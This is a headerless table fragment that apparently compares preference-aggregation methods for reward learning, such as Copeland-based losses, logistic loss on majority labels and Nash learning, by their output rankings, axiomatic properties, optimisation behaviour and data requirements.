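| Soft Copeland loss | Kemeny or Borda ranking, depending on its settings | Same as for the sigmoid loss | Kept only if the penalty is weak enough | Non-convex, with vanishing gradients | One label per pair can be enough |
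| Logistic loss on majority labels | Copeland ranking with unrestricted rewards | Kept with unrestricted rewards, not always with linear ones | Kept; linear weights must be free to grow | Convex in the rewards | Many labels per pair, especially if majorities are close |
| Leximax Copeland with Pareto constraints | A ranking that a linear reward can express | Kept if every voter's ranking is linear | Kept if every voter's ranking is linear | A series of linear programs; no loss for a neural network | Majority and unanimous preferences on all pairs |
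| Linear reward with slack | A ranking of the training options | Kept for the training options only | Kept for the training options only | One linear program | Majority preferences on all pairs |
| Nash learning without a penalty | A probability for each response | Never produces a response if everyone prefers another available one | Always produces the Condorcet winner if there is one | A two-player game that may circle | A preference model and fresh comparisons during training |
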